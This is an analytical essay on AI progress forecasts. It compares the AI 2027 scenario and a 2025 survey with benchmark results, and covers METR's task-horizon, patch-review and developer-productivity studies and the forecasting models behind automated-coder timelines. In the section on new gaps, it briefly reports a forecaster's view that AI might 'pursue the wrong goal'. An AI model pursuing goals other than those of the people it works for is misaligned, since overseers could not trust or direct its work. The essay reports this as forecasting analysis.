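AI Digest's AI 2025 survey offers the best comparison. It collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly readers of the group's newsletter and X posts. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, and most of those who had worked in AI reported five years of experience or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their forecasts are therefore a good test of whether AI 2027's errors were unusual among people who expected fast progress, but not of how well experts in general would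 have done.

The last column applies the same calculation as before, dividing the real gain by the gain that the median forecaster expected.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome | Pace against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
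| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

Two of the starting scores come from OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while the survey was open. Some people answered before the announcement, when the best scores were 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath. Measured from 55%, the pace on SWE-bench Verified would be 78%. The OSWorld outcome comes from a scaffold that combined two models. The best single model scored lower, at 66.3%, but was still above the forecast.

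SWE-bench Verified is the only test on which the survey's median forecaster expected too much, and the error resembles AI 2027's. A straight line from 71.7% at the end of 2024 to the median forecast of 88% a year later gives about 82.6% at the end of August, close to AI 2027's 85%. The actual score was 74.5%, so the survey's forecast would have been about eight points too high, and AI 2027's was ten and a half points too high.

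Those who explained their answers said they expected reasoning models to do especially well on coding problems, knew that companies worked hard to raise their scores on this test, and had seen other benchmarks go quickly from 70% to near saturation. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and found the result slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because the error rate it relied on was only 5% to 10% and the many models it had run had solved 87% of the problems between them.

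OpenAI's audit helps to explain the shortfall at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 88%, but an agent that solved every sound problem and no others would score 83.6%. The forecasters had allowed for a ceiling of around 90%, and the actual ceiling was probably several points lower. The audit doesn't explain AI 2027's miss in August, when agents were still failing many sound problems.

On Cybench the forecasters made the opposite mistake and predicted scores that were too low. Some thought the tasks would stay hard, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that made their models look dangerous, but companies did publish them.

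The survey's largest error was on revenue. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was a few months out of date, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure of. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained the real score, so most people had allowed for a disappointing result. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the real figure.

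### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third of the 421 participants in that survey, despite overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In January 2026, she forecast in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the task horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but within about two months she called that forecast much too conservative in a follow-up (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

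In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt extended METR's long-run trend to the end of 2026 and got a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours. An early version of Mythos Preview matched both in April 2026, more than eight months ahead of that trend, though METR's change of task suite may account for part of the difference. Greenblatt has since raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

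Cotra also forecast whether AI would manage ten particular tasks by December 2026, giving half of them about an 80% chance and half about a 20% chance. In August she reviewed these forecasts in Planned Obsolescence (2026) and judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI had already finished a Pokémon game without special help and solved every problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But she found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a wedding with 100 guests was still far beyond it. She pointed out that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. So her estimate may overstate progress on ordinary work.

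AI in 2026 has a pace multiplier of about 1.3 to 1.5 against Cotra's forecasts, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 against AI 2027. The two multipliers cover different things, so they can't be combined into one figure. But AI can be behind AI 2027 and still be well ahead of what Cotra, a successful and fairly bullish forecaster, expected in January.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) and members of the public. They forecast near-term growth in METR's horizons and, separately, the arrival of AGI. Separate questions make sense because someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to come late. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who disagree about AGI by decades, largely because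 Erdil considers benchmarks a much poorer guide to it than Lifland does.

### Which misses belong to AI 2027?

AI 2027's miss on SWE-bench Verified is a poor reason to reject it in favour of a slower forecast, because people with different expectations made much the same mistake. In the AI 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did only slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, and the difference may have been due to chance. The respondents came from a fairly narrow group, though, so they may have shared a bias towards expecting fast progress on coding.

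AI 2027 was more accurate than the survey's forecasters on some other measures. It forecast a score of 85% on Cybench by early 2026, while the survey's median forecast for a few months earlier was 62%. It also predicted that the leading company would have annualised revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey's median forecast for the combined revenue of three companies was lower than OpenAI's revenue alone. Both AI 2027 and the survey overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

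The overestimate of uplift is more damaging to AI 2027, since much of the scenario's speed in late 2026 and 2027 comes from AI-assisted research. In the scenario, AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February, the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's technical staff had reported that AI sped up their coding by a median factor of two. It judged that this implied much less than a doubling for research as a whole, because experiments also have to wait for computing power. A lower starting level delays when AI's help makes a large difference, even if uplift has since grown about as fast as AI 2027 predicted.

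## Does a high score mean that an agent can do the job?

A high score on a coding test shows that an agent can write code that passes tests, which is only part of a programmer's job. Maintainers (the people who look after a software project) who reviewed AI patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests would have rejected about half of them. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Yet by mid-2026, agents working alone could rebuild whole programs that would take a person weeks. These results are compatible because agents do much better on work that they can easily check for themselves, and much of a programmer's work is hard for them to check.

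### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

In AI 2027, the coding agents of mid-2025 take instructions over Slack and change code on their own. In real work, somebody then has to review the change and decide whether to merge it into the project, but SWE-bench Verified has no such step.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch. For each patch, they decided whether they would merge it and, if not, gave their main reason.

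Maintainers can reject human work too, so METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with an acceptable patch for 34% of the issues would score 50%. Even after this correction, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. If maintainers also rejected half of the passing patches from an agent at AI 2027's threshold of 85%, that agent would have an acceptable patch for only a little over 40% of the issues.

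Some of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the reported problem, although they had passed the tests. Most of the faults OpenAI found in the benchmark were the opposite error, with tests rejecting good patches.

The reasons for rejection changed from model to model, and agents were getting closer to acceptable work even when the acceptance rate barely moved. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

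METR also converted both standards into task horizons. Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and eight minutes when graded by the maintainers. That sixfold difference is about 2.6 doublings, or 11 months of progress at METR's doubling time of 129 days. But these estimates probably exaggerate the gap. The issues in SWE-bench Verified vary little in how long they take to fix, which makes horizons hard to estimate. And if difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found on METR's own tasks, a modest fall in the success rate could cut a horizon from 50 minutes to eight.

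The study was also harder on the AI than real work would be in one important way, since each model had a single attempt and couldn't revise its patch after a review, as human developers usually do. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The study included no model from 2026, so we can't tell from it how many of Claude Mythos Preview's patches that pass the tests would be accepted by a maintainer. Maintainer scores seemed to rise about ten points a year more slowly than test scores, but when METR counted only the best models of their time, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

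An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on larger changes. The 18 issues came from two big open-source projects, and each had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve. One was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The model passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then inspected 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of these had passed the human-written tests, but none of the four included adequate tests of its own, and three lacked proper documentation.

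A patch that isn't ready to merge can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed the tests, whereas the maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve the issues themselves. Starting from the agent's patch would save about two thirds of that time, though the estimate is rough and leaves out the time needed to instruct the agent.

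### Untidy tasks and newcomers

The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons are tidier than most office work. A program scores every attempt, no other people or agents are involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Few tasks require the AI to manage a limited resource, and the situation seldom changes unless the AI changes it.

Kwa and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel and whether the environment changes. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, their performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This suggests that messiness delays when AI can do a task but doesn't prevent it. This evidence is limited because even the messier half of METR's tasks were scored automatically.

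Lack of context is a separate difficulty, and it probably explains why contractors were so much slower than maintainers at fixing issues in METR's own software. When a missing image file stopped a program that draws charts, a maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. Another issue took the maintainer 20 minutes and the contractor 113, and the contractor's patch still needed changes before anyone could merge it.

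An experienced maintainer remembers similar bugs, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick repair or a thorough one. A newcomer has to find all this out. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts, they found that on the shortest tasks (5 to 15 minutes), people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten.

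AI agents read quickly and remember many commands, so they can save much of the time a person would need for a task, even if they're no better at the hard part. On METR's internal issues, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This is one reason METR says that an AI with an eight-hour horizon couldn't automate all jobs. Another is that most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score.

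The lack of context may matter less as horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one month partly because new employees begin to produce value after about that long. An AI that could handle month-long tasks might be able to learn about a project as a new employee does, and then do work that requires that knowledge. But METR's tasks don't test this, because they are designed to need little context.

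### How reliable does an agent have to be?

A 50% success rate is fine for work that someone will check, but not for an agent that works unsupervised. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Even an 80% success rate is low for work in which each step depends on the last. If nobody corrects its mistakes, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete five steps in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

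An employer might want to know the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure this. Extrapolating from the existing results doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate varies widely with the choice of curve.

Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. METR's logistic curve through these two points gives a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. Toby Ord has suggested another curve, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also discusses. If a long task is a series of steps and the AI can fail at any of them, its chance of success should halve each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount:

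p = 0.5^(t/h)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the 50% horizon. With h at 17.4 hours, p is 0.99 for a task of about 15 minutes. This is more than four times the length that the logistic curve gives for the same chance of success, and both lengths are far shorter than the horizon in the headlines. Both lengths are calculated rather than measured, so an employer would have to test the agent on the actual work.

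People aren't perfectly reliable either. Measured the same way, METR's contractors had a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, because their payment scheme encouraged people to give up on hard tasks and move on to easier ones. The fair comparison for an agent is therefore a worker whose failures are rare enough, or obvious enough, for colleagues to deal with.

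### Horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks to see whether software was unusual. Most of the benchmarks had no published results for individual tasks, so METR often had to assume how steeply success falls with task length.

| Field | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
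| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Computer use was far behind coding but had not necessarily stalled. If coding agents had a time horizon of 100 minutes and computer-use agents had one of two minutes, the computer-use agents were 5.6 doublings behind. If their horizon doubled every four months, they would reach a 100-minute horizon in a little under two years.

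METR's trend for computer use, a two-minute horizon in March 2025 that doubled every four months, implied a horizon of about half an hour by the summer of 2026. In Snorkel AI's two entries for OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 31% and 44% of tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. If METR's assumed slope of 0.6 applies and every task is treated as having the median length, these scores correspond to horizons of about 40 and 75 minutes. So computer use seems to have improved at least as fast as METR's trend, though the two tests differ and the calculation is crude.

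Slow progress in self-driving is a reason not to assume that AI will improve quickly at every skill. The self-driving horizon doubles every 20 months, so it grows 2.3 times in two years, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64 times. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

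A horizon may not be a sensible measure for some kinds of work. METR found that the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it. The price of a freelance programming job was also a poor guide to whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. A single figure for "the tasks AI can do" would hide these differences. If a job requires several skills, the one that improves most slowly may determine when AI can do the job.

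### Do programmers work faster with AI?

A more direct way to find out whether agents are useful is to give them to working programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on mature projects and had an average of five years' experience with them. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

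Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers mistook a slowdown for a speedup, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers report large speedups.

This result came from the period when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. METR suspects that the gap between passing tests and producing mergeable work helps explain why such a capable model didn't save time. These were also conditions in which AI could help least, because the developers knew their projects very well and the projects had high standards.

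METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these results alone don't prove that AI had begun to save time.

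METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

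Suppose that AI saves 5% of the time spent on tasks that make up 70% of someone's working time, and 50% on the rest. The overall saving is 18.5%, but if that person keeps every task in the second group out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of only 5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated an overall speedup of 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large benefits.

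Time also became harder to measure. Some developers set an agent to work on one task and did something else while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest "material acceleration", but the full post calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement. The safest conclusion is that the slowdown of early 2025 had probably ended by the end of the year. The trial couldn't show how large the benefit had become.

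A large increase in coding needn't lead to a similar increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%. At the upper figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. These figures don't show how much of the extra code improved the releases, was waiting for review or was of little use, but they make it hard to treat the amount of code AI writes as a measure of what programmers achieve.

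### Whole programs without human help

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary benchmarks understate what agents can do. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes giving AI agents two very large software projects, each of which he thought would take a person between 3 and 30 years. He chose projects whose results a program could easily check. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. On one project, their software came close to matching or beating a commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features.

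He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, some of which he could reuse. He also had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going when they stopped too early. This is fairly close to AI 2027's description of Agent-1 as a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between one month and several years on projects of this kind that didn't need many new ideas. This was at least 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, and he had expected it to be about four times. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter. He also believes that horizons on such projects are already growing superexponentially, as AI 2027 assumed. An agent that can always notice and repair its mistakes has no obvious limit on the length of its projects. But these are one researcher's estimates from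 a handful of projects, and he kept the details of the two largest private, so outsiders can't check them.

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code or using the internet. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI and METR estimate that the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At 40 hours a week, the agent's work cost between about 40 cents and $3 per estimated hour of human work.

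MirrorCode gives agents far more time and money than most benchmarks, where a task typically costs $1 to $10. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 scored highest overall, at 56%, but every model failed the most complex tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

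Memorisation could account for some of the success, because the original programs are public and models have probably seen their code in training. But models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation. A more serious limitation is that few jobs consist of copying an existing program. Someone who helped develop MirrorCode's tasks at METR also acknowledged, in a reply to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, that the tasks turned out not to be very representative of those in METR's existing suite, so MirrorCode's results can't simply be used to extend METR's horizons.

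### Why checking makes such a difference

An agent rebuilding a program can compare its version's output with the correct output, find a difference, change the code and try again. It can do this thousands of times without asking anyone. A maintainer's opinion of a patch is harder to get, and the agent can't get it by running a program.

Suppose that a project has 100 steps and an agent has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake on each. If it can't detect its mistakes, it will complete the project less than 1% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). If tests reveal 99% of the mistakes and the agent repairs those, it will succeed about 95% of the time (0.9995¹⁰⁰), even though it makes mistakes just as often.

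Easy checking also helps before an agent starts work, because companies can train models on tasks that a program can score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that all of METR's original tasks were of this kind, which is where reinforcement learning works best. Greenblatt therefore separates tasks that the agent can check itself from tasks that only its trainers or testers can easily check. The evidence fits this division fairly well:

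| Who can easily check the work | Example | What agents achieved |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, as it works | Rebuilding gotree | 2 to 17 weeks of human work in 14 hours |
| A tester's program, after the agent has finished | SWE-bench Verified | 50-minute horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Only an experienced person | Whether a maintainer would merge the patch | Eight-minute horizon for the same model |

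The models differ in age, so the table overstates how much of the gap comes from ease of checking. But Greenblatt's comparison at a single date shows the same pattern. He estimated that horizons on the easily checked projects were at least 20 times as long as those on METR's suite, while horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were only a third to a half as long as those on the suite.

Agents can fail at a task even when their work is easy to check. MirrorCode's hardest programs are as easy to check as gotree, but agents still fail to rebuild them. Greenblatt gave his agents an AI research task with a clear measure of success, and they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. He considers poor judgement the main obstacle in his own attempts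 to automate research, and thinks agents' judgement is improving substantially more slowly than their other skills.

A company can, however, increase the amount of its work that agents can check and do well by writing precise specifications and thorough tests. METR also raises the possibility that documentation and tidy code will matter less once agents maintain the software instead of people, but considers this somewhat unlikely because such standards help any large project grow.

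## Can benchmarks show how close AI is to automating AI research?

Benchmark scores alone can't show how close AI is to automating AI research, because no test covers everything a research team does. Forecasters have to guess how much harder the rest of the work is, and their guesses differ by years. How fast scores rise is more informative. In AI 2027, AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and benchmark results inside Anthropic suggest that AI was already helping about that much there in October. But that estimate is very uncertain, and people were still directing the research.

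### From RE-Bench to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic's second forecasting model, called benchmarks and gaps, starts on the date when AI saturates RE-Bench with a score of 1.5. It then adds the time AI needs to get from the benchmark's short, well-defined problems to the work of an AI company's best engineer. Lifland gave this model considerably more weight than the one that extends task horizons, because it estimates each remaining difficulty separately instead of combining them all into one very long horizon.

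The model has seven gaps, and the AI closes each one by reaching a harder milestone. It must first complete month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests. Then it must do the same in files totalling more than 500,000 lines, and after that without the tests and with only a vague description of the goal. The next two milestones are projects that span several codebases and then the actual projects of AI companies. The AI must also become as fast and cheap as the definition of a superhuman coder requires. The seventh gap is an allowance for unforeseen obstacles.

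The table gives median estimates in months, assuming that AI keeps progressing at its 2024 rate. FutureSearch's figures combine the views of two professional forecasters.

| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 | −5.3 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 11 | +8.0 |
| Missing feedback | 6 | 18.3 | +12.3 |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 2.4 | +0.7 |
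| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 | +6.6 |
| Unknown obstacles | 5.5 | 14.7 | +9.2 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 | +32.1 |

If AI saturated RE-Bench in mid-2026, adding Lifland's gaps to that date would put the superhuman coder in January 2030, and adding FutureSearch's would put it in September 2032. The model itself gives earlier dates because it assumes that AI speeds up research along the way. Its published medians were December 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's corrections of May 2025 moved his median to March 2030.

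Missing feedback and unknown obstacles account for two thirds of the difference between the two forecasts. They are also among the gaps with the least data. The forecasters could use past trends to estimate the gaps in task length and cost, but had to rely mostly on intuition for the rest.

Lifland's estimate of six months for missing feedback shows how rough these estimates are. He started with best-of-k sampling, which needs a score to pick the best attempt, and guessed that losing it would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He guessed that working with very little feedback would be 2 to 10 times as big a step, but that reaching the earlier milestones would cover 50% to 90% of it, leaving 10% to 50%. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the three ranges gives about four months. Lifland asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months and thought this looked about right.

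FutureSearch was more pessimistic because of how AI agents had worked on RE-Bench. The agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Much of the agents' success came from making small changes to the initial settings and seeing what helped, which is hard to do without a score. FutureSearch also pointed out that real projects involve dozens of people whose goals conflict and change, so the AI would have to remember what each person wants.

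Greenblatt's 2026 estimates suggest that FutureSearch was closer on the feedback gap. His horizons for easily checked projects were at least 40 to 60 times as long as those for ordinary tasks inside AI companies, a difference of more than five doublings. At the 4.5 months per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, ordinary work is about two years behind. Two years probably overstates the feedback gap, because Greenblatt's easily checked projects also needed few new ideas, but it is much closer to 18 months than to six.

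The model's timeline starts when AI saturates RE-Bench, and nobody can yet say when that should be. A curve fitted to past scores predicted saturation at some point in 2026, while Lifland's own range ran from September 2025 to the start of 2031. The best published score is still the 1.13 from the end of 2025. Without a newer score, an outsider can't tell whether AI has reached saturation, let alone how quickly it is closing the gaps.

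### Do new gaps appear as old ones close?

One critic argued that forecasts of this kind have a poor record because people are bad at judging which abilities a task requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. The critic also noted that the list left out the gap people discuss most, whether language models can come up with new ideas. Some skills may also be impossible to test, such as knowing from experience which approach suits a particular organisation.

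One of the forecasters replied that coding requires few original ideas, and that AI could already produce some. The forecaster added that it had generally been clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding or AGI, but conceded that people had once thought chess required general intelligence, and that this should make everyone more careful.

The reply about original ideas is reasonable for a superhuman coder, which only has to carry out experiments that people have chosen. It is less convincing for the later stages of AI 2027, when AI takes over choosing the experiments within months.

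The objection has also gained some support since April 2025. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast update, Brendan Halstead, who had joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster, thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would become the bottleneck for automated coding. He meant roughly that AI might have the technical skill but reason badly about what is true or pursue the wrong goal. The 2025 list has no separate entry for either problem. In the same update, Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for a shortage of training data and for unknown flaws in the model. An allowance for unknowns can cover new obstacles like these, but Lifland's original allowance of five and a half months now looks small.

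### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had stopped trying to measure gaps one by one. It still used task horizons to estimate how capable AI must be to become an automated coder, but it added estimates based on coding uplift and company revenue. Horizons had two serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much faster each doubling will be than the last.

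Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. If the present uplift is u, the uplift at the automated coder is U, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the automated coder in May 2028. In the group's full model, doublings get shorter as AI approaches full automation, and the median is October 2027, according to a figure that a reader quoted in the comments.

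The formula depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody can measure well:

| Present coding uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder, other settings unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's trial with developers | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

The low figure probably understates uplift, because developers withheld from METR's trial some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. The high figure is self-reported. METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff on their AI use for its sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing. It added that its own research had shown people's answers to such questions to be badly calibrated.

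Anthropic's surveys also influenced the doubling time. Between September 2025 and April 2026 the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, so the part above 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. He argued correctly that staff who always exaggerate by the same factor would not distort the growth rate, but the two figures come from different surveys. The 1.25 is a median among 30 of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code, and the 4 is a geometric mean.

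A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the more basic objection that no amount of uplift, not even a 20-fold speedup, shows that a company could do without programmers. The reply was that AI is taking over coding gradually, so growing uplift indicates how close it is to doing all of it. That is plausible for most of the work, but if only people can do one essential task, the company would still need its engineers even if uplift were very high.

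The group fits a curve linking the leading AI company's annualised revenue to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, find the matching index score and use their model to predict when AI will reach it. They expect growth to slow, and use a median rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year.

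Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but the forecast depends on which company's revenue is used. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Anthropic's growth at about ten times a year and OpenAI's at three to four times. If, purely for illustration, an automated coder corresponded to 20 times today's revenue, a company would reach that level in 16 months at Anthropic's growth rate and in about 29 at OpenAI's. Revenue can also rise because a company sells more of what it already has, or stall because competitors cut their prices.

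### How much does the agreement prove?

The group estimated similar dates for the automated coder from horizons, uplift and revenue, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The three estimates use different data, from METR's tests, staff surveys and company accounts. Kokotajlo also says that he guessed the settings without working out which dates they would produce.

But each method only sets the level of capability that an automated coder requires. All three then use the same model of computing power and research progress to predict when AI will reach that level. If companies build data centres more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early, even if they agree.

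The same forecasters also chose the settings for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before choosing his uplift settings. The table of uplifts shows how much such bias could change the results, since defensible values for one setting give dates more than two and a half years apart. So the agreement mostly shows that the forecasters' beliefs about horizons, uplift and revenue are consistent with each other. The agreement would be stronger evidence if separate groups had chosen the settings.

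### How much of the research does AI do?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Claude was at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

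Anthropic reported these figures about itself, using an index it designed from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company warned about the risk of AI grading AI and the lack of a standard method. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artifact of the grading, but the exact share is not very reliable.

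The share also doesn't show how much faster research goes. If the tasks Claude leads had taken up 26% of researchers' time and now took none, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work (1/0.74). AI's help with other tasks would raise this figure, and time spent supervising Claude would lower it.

A speedup in coding speeds up research as a whole by even less. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. For example, if researchers spend half their time coding, coding four times as fast lets them do 1.6 times as much, and even instant coding would only double their output. Kwa presents the analysis as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic similarly thought that making researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%, because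 experiments also have to wait for computing power.

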